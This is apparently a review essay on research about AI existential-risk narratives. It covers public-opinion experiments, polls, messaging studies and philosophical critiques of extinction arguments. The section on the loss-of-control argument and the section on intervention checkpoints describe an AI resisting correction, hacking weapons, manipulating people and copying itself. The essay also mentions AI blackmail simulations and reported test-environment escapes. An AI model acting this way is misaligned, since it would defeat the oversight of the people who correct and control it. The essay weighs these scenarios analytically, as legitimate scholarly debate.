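The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to immediate harms, such as fraud, bias and job loss. Nature's editors relied on it in 2023, as did Lennard in 2026. It may be about money and legislators' time, in which case surveys of the public can't settle it. It may also be about ordinary people, who might care less about a biased algorithm after reading that AI could kill everyone.

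*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim about ordinary people in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they couldn't later pick whichever comparison looked best. Each experiment used different people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

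Each experiment had four main groups. One read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks. A second read five about its immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the style would be the same for every group. Everyone then rated various outcomes of AI.

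The table gives the effect of the existential headlines on the average rating.

| What people rated | Scale | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | February | +0.28 | Under 0.005 |
| | 1–5 | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | February | +0.18 | Under 0.005 |
| | 1–5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
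| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The average would rise by 0.28 if 28 in every 100 readers moved up one point and the rest stayed where they were. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually count anything under 0.05 as a finding. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so even if the headlines had no effect, three or four results would be expected to fall under 0.05 by luck (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). Adjusted p-values correct for this by setting a stricter standard when there are more tests.

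By that standard, the existential headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing existential risks. The result is less secure than it looks in the table, because when the same question was asked on a ten-point scale in June, ratings rose by 0.31 points, with an adjusted p-value of 0.25.

The only sign of distraction is a fall of 0.42 in May, when people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is so close to the usual threshold of 0.05 that missing it is a weak reason to dismiss the fall. A better reason for doubt is that a larger sample in June showed a small rise. The June result is also uncertain, since its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A fall as large as the one in May is therefore unlikely, but a small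 one is still possible.

In February, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, which is the opposite of distraction. One frightening story about AI may have made people readier to believe another. The effect was smaller in June and was not statistically significant after the adjustment. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of public attitudes, provides some support for the effect. It found that people who feared that AI might become uncontrollable also tended to worry more about misinformation. But this is only a correlation, and it may arise because some people worry more in general.

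The paper's title says flatly that existential-risk narratives "do not distract". In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more carefully that talk of distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones, which fits the results better.

### What the ratings leave out

The clearest effect in these experiments depends on a question that combines what AI will do with what it could do. To measure capability, Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rate "how likely you think it is AI will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone who thinks AI could wipe out humanity but almost certainly won't has no good way to answer. Hoes and Gilardi noticed after February that the question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. But the effects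 they report for existential risk itself all come from the older question, so these results don't show whether the headlines made extinction seem more likely or only more possible.

Participants remained more worried about immediate harms than existential risks. In June, they rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms and thought these were more likely to occur. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though human extinction would be worse than harms such as biased hiring software. Perhaps many participants didn't take the existential scenarios literally, or perhaps they had rated the impact of immediate harms so high that the ten-point scale left little room for a higher rating.

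A person can also give both extinction and misinformation a nine, but can't spend the same hour or dollar on both. If distraction works by using up time and money, it could happen without changing the ratings.

The experiments also measured only the effect of reading five headlines in one sitting, so they can't show whether it lasted until the following week. By 2024, most participants, including those in the control group, had probably already come across the idea that AI might end humanity. The experiments can't show how the news of 2023 had already affected them.

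### A longer read

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people much more to read than a headline. They recruited Americans without a background in computer science between January and May 2026, and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of three articles totaling seven or eight pages, and then answered more questions.

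The researchers mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms affects readers. Four of the packets were neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, each in two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers included a fifth, which they called the Doomsday packet, to check that reading could change opinions at all in a single session. Its 97 readers got excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks by the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times article about Hinton leaving Google, and a report by Anthropic on simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. One passage warned that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

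Two of 13 outcomes clearly shifted among readers of the Doomsday packet. These readers took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The evidence favored no change on three outcomes and was inconclusive on the other eight, including loss of control.

| Average on a five-point scale | Before | After | Change | Change with the other four packets |
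|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society (higher is more positive) | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Confidence in safety testing | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Agreement that humans may lose control | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.29 to −0.75 |

Hou and colleagues call the packet's effect substantial. The evidence that it changed views of AI's effect on society is overwhelming. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning the data are about 147,000 times more probable if the packet had an effect than if it had none. But a Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not how large the change was. Views changed by 0.40, a tenth of the scale's range.

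The apparent drop in fear of losing control in the last row of the table is more likely due to a change in the questions than to reading about doom. Before reading, people judged mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards, they judged stronger ones, such as that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but it fell least among those who had read the Doomsday packet, so the packet may well have made them more worried than they would otherwise have been. The researchers didn't test this difference between groups, and judged the packet only by comparing its readers' answers before and after.

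Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. This weakens the claim by Markelius and colleagues that such language is to blame for public alarm. It also weakens the case for measuring "AI anxiety" by whether a headline describes AI doing something people normally do, as Sanguinetti and Palomo did. An effect might still build up over years of reading, but a one-session study couldn't show this.

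### A talk at Harvard

A live speaker can have a larger effect on newcomers. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, gave a 13-minute talk about the book at Harvard. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections and prompting him to explain his case. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

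Eighty-nine people twice estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent, but people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by only one, from 40–60 to 60–80 percent. The average rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down.

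Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine went up and none went down. None of the ten self-described experts went up, and two went down. Ten people are too few to show that experts resist the argument, but the pattern across all the groups suggests that it has the most effect on people the first time they hear it.

Kestin and Soares had no control group, and one of them gave the talk whose persuasiveness they were measuring. About 180 people attended, and half of them are missing from the comparison. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and even before the talk their estimates of the risk were far above those in surveys of AI researchers. Some may also have given a higher number afterward out of politeness. Whether the talk informed or misled its audience depends on how high the true risk is, which the survey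 could not measure.

### Dutch news and Dutch opinion

Outside experiments, people choose what to read and soon forget much of it. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) looked for effects of ordinary news on a panel of Dutch adults surveyed four times between January and October 2023. The analysis began with 1,212 people and ended with 750. The researchers collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from Dutch newspapers and news sites, and used software to rate each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative. They combined these ratings with how often each person used each outlet to estimate what news that person had been exposed to.

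People learned about ChatGPT from the news. The share who had heard of it rose from 56 to 88 percent. Among people who had not yet heard of it, the statistical model predicted that 54 percent of those with high exposure to ChatGPT news would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45 percent of those with low exposure.

The tone of the news had no detectable effect on what people thought. Those who had heard of ChatGPT placed themselves on a seven-point scale from "ChatGPT will make society worse" to "ChatGPT will make society better". The average was 3.58 in the first survey, 3.32 in March and April, 3.54 in the summer and 3.59 in the autumn, always slightly on the pessimistic side of the midpoint. The low point came around the time of the pause letter, but the letter may not have caused it, because the group answering the question had also changed as many more people heard of ChatGPT.

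Dubèl and colleagues conclude that neither the news nor public opinion showed a moral panic, meaning a wave of exaggerated public alarm. But their study is a weak test of catastrophic messages. An article could report Hinton's fear of human extinction and still count as neutral if it mentioned ChatGPT once, in a neutral sentence. The researchers also didn't know which articles anyone had seen, because they relied on an earlier survey in which people described their usual reading.

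### What people tell pollsters

Large majorities say they are worried about AI, both about extinction and about more immediate problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) brings together several 2025 polls, including a Seismic Foundation poll of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports survey results from the United States, Germany and Italy, collected in late 2024. Kestin and Soares cite two older surveys that used the wording of the extinction statement.

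| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | 70% agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war |
| Harvard Undergraduate Association, 2024 | 273 students | About 40% agreed with the same statement |
| Battiston and colleagues, late 2024 | 3,304 people in three countries | 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 24% expected it to increase it |
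| Seismic Foundation, June 2025 | About 10,000 people in five countries | 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, and 60% about its effect on relationships |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 2025 | Americans | 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% that it could stir up political chaos |

The extinction statement is about priority, not likelihood, so the 70 percent in the YouGov poll doesn't measure how many voters expected a catastrophe. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, most people polled consider catastrophic risks from AI unlikely, though around 60 percent say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

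The 60 percent who worry about loss of control is about the same as the share concerned about nearer harms, such as those to jobs or relationships. But people can find something worrying without considering it a priority. When the Seismic Foundation asked people to rank AI as a whole against other problems, it came low, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

None of these polls is recent enough to reflect the warnings of Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano.

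### Whether extinction warnings move people to act

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that talk of extinction has failed to mobilize the public. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and an agency called Blue State, and they want a public movement for AI regulation. They believe the risk of extinction is real, but they recommend talking about jobs and children because they hope that laws passed for those reasons, such as compulsory safety tests, would also reduce that risk.

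A survey in October 2025 tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes participants choose between messages they could otherwise rate equally. Jobs ranked as the most compelling theme, followed by children. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though 18-to-24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

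The result shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them works. One theme would have come last even if all 18 messages would have led people to protest. Each theme also had only three messages. Mental health did badly largely because of one message about a chatbot therapist who made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore", and a different three messages about extinction might have scored differently. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, so people don't seem to reject every message about mass death.

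The paper offers three psychological explanations for the failure. People push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three explanations come from research on other subjects, and the paper says it has no direct evidence that they apply to AI.

One objection is that people protested in large numbers against nuclear war, which also threatened to kill nearly everyone. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, influenced public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war wasn't abstract, because viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about AI should become more effective once people have seen AI do serious damage. The reaction to Coxon fits this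 prediction, since he attributed it to the recent cyberattacks. It also makes the paper's claim that years of such warnings had produced no public movement seem dated, although a hundred million views don't amount to a movement.

People who want regulation don't necessarily act to get it. Battiston and colleagues randomly assigned 11,418 people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about the economic effects of automation and AI, or no statement. The pessimistic statement, about lost jobs and worse working conditions, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. The optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. Participants could also choose a petition to support on Change.org. Almost 43 percent said they intended to sign one, but only about 3 percent did.

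None of the statements were about extinction, so the 6.7 points don't measure the effect of an extinction warning. But the gap between 43 and 3 percent is a reason for caution about every survey described here. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI regulation and willingness to sign a petition, but they don't discuss the results in their article.

### Whether fear sells AI

Critics such as Bourne suspect that warnings of doom help sell the technology. None of these experiments tests that directly, and a limited search found no other that does. Researchers could test it directly by giving fund managers the same company prospectus, with or without a warning of extinction from the company's chief executive, and comparing how much they would invest.

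For the alleged effect to occur, a warning has to make people think AI is powerful, and they then have to conclude that it is worth buying or funding. Hoes and Gilardi's results support part of the first step, since existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to do harm. But people can think AI is capable of disaster without thinking it is useful. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, among people with an opinion, the share who expected AI to match or surpass human doctors within 10 to 20 years fell from 35 percent before the Doomsday packet to 31 percent after it. That small fall could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that doomsday messages make AI look more impressive. The packet also didn't change people's overall expectations about AI replacing human workers.

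Other experiments suggest that hopeful messages win more support for AI than frightening ones. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample, found that people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a "Pandora's box". The questions covered developing, funding and banning AI. Pictures of menacing movie robots made no difference. The comparison between the two messages doesn't show whether the hopeful one raised support or the frightening one lowered it.

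Hopeful messages also did more to raise support for public subsidies. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told some of their 2,142 American participants about AI's benefits for the environment. This made them less supportive of regulation and more willing to have the government subsidize AI adoption. Battiston and colleagues' optimistic statement raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.3 points, and their balanced statement raised it by 3.6.

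These findings are indirect evidence against a sales effect on the general public, because most of the messages weren't about extinction. They tell us less about investors, executives and government officials, the people critics usually have in mind. An investor who hears that AI might overthrow governments may draw a different conclusion than a survey respondent would, and has far more money to act on it.

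## Whether the arguments behind the warnings are sound

Calling a warning hype implies that the case behind it is weak. Researchers disagree about whether it is, partly because they examined different things. Some judged academic papers on AI and extinction, others judged the honesty of the people who warn about it, and others judged critics' replies in newspapers. None of this settles how likely a disaster is, since people can write bad papers about a real danger.

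### The argument itself

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, lay out the usual argument about loss of control in five steps:

1. People can't fully specify what they want. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat.
2. Whatever its final goal, a capable AI will do better at it by staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping the goal unchanged. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.
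3. An AI that can improve AI may enter a cycle of self-improvement and soon far surpass people.
4. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it resists, because correction would keep it from its goal.
5. By then it is too capable for anyone to stop.

Some arguments for the warnings rest on fewer assumptions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes an essay by Alex Flint with four premises: highly capable AI is likely this century, rapid shifts in power have been dangerous in the past, companies competing for profit without coordination add to the danger, and prudence calls for precaution. Flint doesn't mention runaway self-improvement or machines with goals of their own, so refuting those ideas doesn't refute his argument. He also concludes only that people should take the risk seriously, not that disaster is likely.

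Malicious people could also use AI to cause a catastrophe, even if the AI does only what they tell it to do. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who used an AI system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known.

The investor Marc Andreessen rejects the loss-of-control argument as contradictory. According to the reconstruction of his reasoning in *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, doomsayers imagine an AI clever enough to destroy the world, yet so limited that a bug or blind obedience to a rule sends it off course. But a system can understand what people want and still do something else. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio compares such a system to lawyers who know exactly what the legislators intended but look for a way to maximize profit within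 the letter of the law.

Andreessen also calls the claims unfalsifiable, but researchers can test several steps in the arguments, such as whether AI systems resist being switched off and how much they speed up AI research.

### Eighty-one papers

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review what scholars take for granted when they write about AI escaping human control. On 27 September 2024, they searched two databases of academic literature, Scopus and Web of Science, for articles that mention AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, and for articles about "rogue" or uncontrollable AI. They chose these databases because journals must meet strict standards to be included, which they expected to ensure careful argument.

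The search produced 233 records. Removing 45 duplicates left 188, and screening the abstracts left 110. The team dropped another 29 after a full reading showed they did not fit the criteria. At least two of the three authors read each of the remaining 81.

Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers they reviewed define AI as a rival to humans, and a considerable proportion attribute a mind to it. One author defines intelligent machines as sentient ones. Another expects AI to develop motives as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Bareis and colleagues object that these authors assume machine consciousness, although philosophers and neuroscientists have disputed for decades whether computation could produce it.

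Many of the papers also give probabilities or dates for their predictions. Alexey Turchin gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving within a few years and assumes that it will endanger humanity as soon as it exists. Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think that such calculations make guesses look objective. Reassuring numbers can be as speculative as frightening ones, and Bareis and colleagues include one among their examples. By their account, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini suggest that a certain kind of AI agent could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 percent.

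Almost none of the papers discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics. This gap doesn't necessarily make their warnings too alarming. A chip shortage or a financial crash could delay dangerous AI, but competition could lead companies to skip safety checks.

The complaint about consciousness is fair when a paper's argument relies on AI being conscious, but the five steps above don't rely on that. Bengio points out that an AI may not need to be conscious to be dangerous, because the danger depends on its abilities and goals. Dung defines a dangerous system by its abilities in areas such as planning, persuasion and hacking. Bareis and colleagues treat this as a narrow engineering view of intelligence, but researchers can test for those abilities, which is an advantage.

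The review uses words such as "many" and "widespread" to describe how common these faults are, and gives no numbers. It also doesn't separate the best arguments from the worst. The paper that equates intelligence with sentience applies the ideas of the theologian Romano Guardini to "evil machines", and its weaknesses are little evidence against Dung's argument. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures in these papers are more "wishful worries" than plausible trajectories that policymakers must prioritize. To show that, they would have had to refute the strongest papers, but they only describe the typical one.

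One of the 81 papers comes closer to a refutation. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion would need growth to continue until machines surpass people by as much as people surpass mice. He sees little evidence that it would last that long. Research becomes less productive as easy discoveries run out, and chipmakers are approaching physical limits.

Thorstad's objection can be put as a simple model. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability multiplies the available research effort by *a* and makes the next doubling take *b* times as much work. Each doubling then takes *b*/*a* times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if *a* is greater than *b* and slows down if it is smaller. Thorstad's bottlenecks are reasons to expect a large *b*. Bengio gives a reason to expect a large *a*: a company that had trained one AI as good as the best human researchers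 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Researchers can try to measure both numbers, and which one is larger may change as AI improves.

Bareis and colleagues also offer a heuristic, a set of questions for judging papers and speeches about AI doom. The main ones are:

- How does the author define AI, and does the subject shift to AGI along the way?
- Does the argument rely on speculative qualities such as consciousness?
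- Does it assume that AI's abilities will grow steadily, exponentially or only under certain conditions?
- Does it treat catastrophe as something that one can calculate?
- Does it use the imagery of rupture and breakthrough?
- Does it consider money, infrastructure, ownership and regulation?
- Does the speaker have an interest in drawing attention to AI?

Paul Christiano's warnings of November 2026 would raise several of these flags, because he puts numbers on the risk of a takeover by superintelligence and sits on OpenAI's board, though he does consider institutions. A reader could use the whole list to decide what to ask him next, but not to judge whether his numbers are too high.

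### What the databases miss

A search for "existential risk" in journal databases finds people who write about the risk in general but misses most of the engineers who study how AI systems fail. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched the same two databases in November 2023 for work on safe, robust or aligned AI. They added papers traced from 11 influential ones, for a total of 383. Most dealt with concrete problems, most commonly systems that break down when their data are noisy or unusual.

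Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that their review leaves out a significant part of the field. AI safety researchers often release papers first as preprints, before peer review, and much of the discussion happens on company websites and on forums such as LessWrong. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which surveys safety research at three AI companies, had to draw on the companies' websites and a preprint server.

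Preprints reach policymakers through public comments on AI regulation. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), preprints made up 41.9 percent of the citations to research articles in these comments (1,867 of 4,451). Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

This work could change the assessment of particular steps. An experiment on whether models resist correction, for example, bears directly on the fourth. But the work does not prove that AI will kill everyone. Most of the research Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found concerns ordinary failures, and they complain that talk of existential risk has overshadowed it.

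### Truth, truthfulness and rightness

Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, judge the extinction argument by the standards of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Habermas contrasts communication that aims at mutual understanding with strategic games, in which people try to get their way by means other than a better argument, such as hidden agendas. A speaker who aims at understanding claims that the assumptions are correct (truth), that the speaker means what they say (truthfulness), and that the statement fits norms people can accept as legitimate (rightness). Listeners can challenge each of these claims.

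They test the argument that AI more intelligent than people is possible, if not inevitable, and could cause human extinction unless people control it. They conclude that the argument fails all three tests.

Some critics of the warnings argue that the idea of an intelligent machine rests on reductionism, the view that physical processes fully explain the mind. They side with philosophers who consider this a conceptual mistake. These philosophers hold that it is the person who thinks and sees, not the brain, and that human understanding depends on having a body and sharing a life with others. The critics compare explaining the mind through physical processes to explaining the 2008 financial crisis in terms of particles.

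Nobody has a physics of banking, but people built banks without one, and the banking crisis still happened. Engineers may likewise build a system that plans better than they do without ever explaining thought. A machine could break into a power grid even if no machine ever understands anything in the human sense. Westerstrand and colleagues admit that the debate about intelligence is much broader than their paper and still open. That would justify calling the premise disputed, but they call the argument scientifically invalid. They also write that AI can't pose an existential risk by itself "any more than any other material object". The escapes from test environments reported in 2026 make this harder to believe than it was in 2024.

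Critics who question the truthfulness of the warnings point to people whose actions don't match their words. Elon Musk signed the pause letter while apparently investing in his own AGI company, and OpenAI called for regulation while lobbying to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law. In September 2023, Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, quoted the extinction statement to the UN General Assembly as "expert consensus". That was an exaggeration, because many experts disagreed with the statement.

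This is reason enough to question some speakers, though an insincere speaker can still make a sound argument. Westerstrand and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine all the public statements, that some proponents are probably sincere, and that nobody can draw firm conclusions without knowing people's motives. They nevertheless refer in their conclusion to the "untruthfulness of the proponents". They also count talk of inevitability as a sign of insincerity. Yet the signatories of the pause letter, one of their main examples, asked companies to stop, which they would hardly have done if they had thought the technology inevitable.

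Some critics question the rightness of the argument because it relies on Western ideas of individual freedom and on longtermism, the view that our actions matter most for their effect on the far future. They add that the benefits of AI go mainly to rich countries, while OpenAI used low-paid workers in Kenya to label data for ChatGPT. These are good reasons to give more people a say over AI, but they don't make a catastrophe less likely. Extinction would also kill people alive today, including those workers, so people can object to it without accepting longtermism.

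### Three popular replies

Critics writing for the general public usually give other reasons for setting the warnings aside. Swoboda and colleagues turned three of the most common into formal arguments and tested them. They note that their reconstructions may not match any individual critic's view. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

The first argument, called the Distraction Argument, has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, allows companies to steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these effects, if they exist, distract from the harm AI does today.

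Swoboda and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that doomsday talk causes these effects. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. In 2024, California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. They also doubt that attention is a fixed quantity, though they accept there may be some trade-offs.

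A few examples can't rule out that the warnings distract people, but the experiments on public opinion didn't reliably find that they do. Even if the warnings are distracting, they could still be true.

According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI can threaten humanity only through human weaknesses, such as carelessness, greed and malice, so reducing those weaknesses would reduce the risk. Its conclusion is that, since there are other good reasons to reduce them, there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or an AI takeover.

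Swoboda and colleagues think the argument fails at this last step, because people may need to study a takeover to find out which weaknesses would lead to one. They also question whether a bad outcome always requires human weakness. Scientists working separately might each act sensibly and still produce discoveries that are dangerous in combination. A defender could reply that failing to coordinate is also a weakness. But if every bad outcome counts as human weakness, the claim becomes trivial and doesn't help people decide what to fix.

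The third is the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it access terrible weapons and fail to switch it off. They could intervene at each point and so prevent the disaster. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the shortest version when he wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one".

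Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail because a superintelligence could hack into weapons systems, manipulate people and copy itself to other computers. They take more seriously the idea that people could decide not to build one, but doubt that people would recognize a dangerous system in time. They also doubt that people would agree to stop, given how the laboratories responded to the pause letter.

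Their reply is weakest on the later checkpoints. They define superintelligence as far surpassing people at virtually everything, then infer that it could overcome each obstacle. A real system might be brilliant at hacking and still depend on people to run power stations and make chips. Blake Richards and his co-authors, whom they cite, argue that such an AI would have reason to keep humanity alive. This dependence wouldn't prevent a takeover, but it could prevent extinction, at least until robots could do the work.

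Swoboda and colleagues claim only that the three popular objections they answer give no compelling reason to discount the risk. Answering those objections doesn't establish that the risk is high, since others remain. For example, Swoboda and colleagues don't address Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion.

### How plausible a catastrophe has to be

Thorstad and Andreessen both say that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the warnings. Replying to the Nature editors who wanted people to stop talking about AI doomsday, he cites the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more unlikely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

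His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The day before its launch in January 1986, the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. NASA officials were "appalled" at the suggestion of a delay, Boisjoly's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

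Price concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because Boisjoly's team had designed the system they were worried about and nobody has yet designed AGI. But far more is at stake with AI. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. He argues that the editors can't have had the expertise to be nearly that sure. He doesn't say whether AI should meet the aviation standard per year, per model or in total.

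Multiplying the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill gives its expected deaths. For a 0.1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people, this is

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000.

The next table does the same for other probabilities. Some come from a late 2022 tournament in which forecasters estimated the probability of extinction by 2100, and one comes from a December 2023 survey of AI researchers that Bengio cites.

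| Probability | Where it comes from | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Median AI researcher, 2023 survey, for extinction-level harm | 400 million |
| 3% | Median AI expert, 2022 tournament | 240 million |
| 0.38% | Median forecasting expert, 2022 tournament | 30 million |
| 0.1% | The example above | 8 million |
| 1 in 10 million | Price's aviation standard | 800 |

Expected deaths are an average over possible outcomes, and in the example either everyone dies or nobody does. The figure doesn't show how many lives a precaution would save, because that depends on how much the precaution lowers the risk. A safety test that cut the chance from 0.1 to 0.09 percent would reduce expected deaths by 800,000.

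### Invented probabilities

This calculation is weak because it works for any catastrophe anyone can imagine. Someone could claim a 0.1 percent chance that halting AI will cause extinction, because people will lack the tools to stop some future plague. That also comes to eight million expected deaths, and the two claims cancel out. Pascal's wager, the argument that a chance of eternal bliss makes it rational to believe in God, has the same weakness. As *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out, many religions make such promises, and there might even be a god who rewards atheists. In the version philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss can justify almost any demand.

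Price and Bengio both answer that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster aren't tiny, and Bengio cites the 5 percent in the table. But this answer relies on the same estimates that critics call invented.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability from past cases or from a reliable theory. Insurers have records of millions of car accidents. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroids strike and can calculate how often a large one will. Extinction by AI has no precedents and no such theory, so forecasters rely on personal judgment. In the 2022 tournament, these judgments differed by a factor of at least 100 even within the middle ranges of the two groups.

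A forecaster's record cannot settle whom to trust either. Suppose that one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, by one common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

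Price answers that decision-makers often have to work with rough, contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. There were no large trials of the Challenger's seals in freezing weather either. This is right, but engineers knew far more about rubber seals than anyone knows about superintelligence. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that probabilities let people check who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects, but object to extending them to extinction.

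The doubts about probabilities also apply to very low ones. Suppose a reader is 99 percent sure that Westerstrand and colleagues are right and machines can never be intelligent enough to threaten humanity. If the reader would put the risk at 10 percent should they be wrong, the overall risk is at least

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001,

or 0.1 percent, which is the eight million expected deaths again. The 10 percent is as invented as any other figure here. But to get down to Price's one in 10 million, the reader would need to be almost certain of a philosophical theory that many experts reject.

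Price's conclusion is compatible with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. He argues that the risk deserves serious assessment, and they argue that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on guesses. Assessment takes few resources, while restrictions can do great harm, so the same weak evidence could justify a research program but not a ban. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented under their essay that if forecasts about AI and extinction are so unreliable, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that.

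## How past expectations compare with what happened

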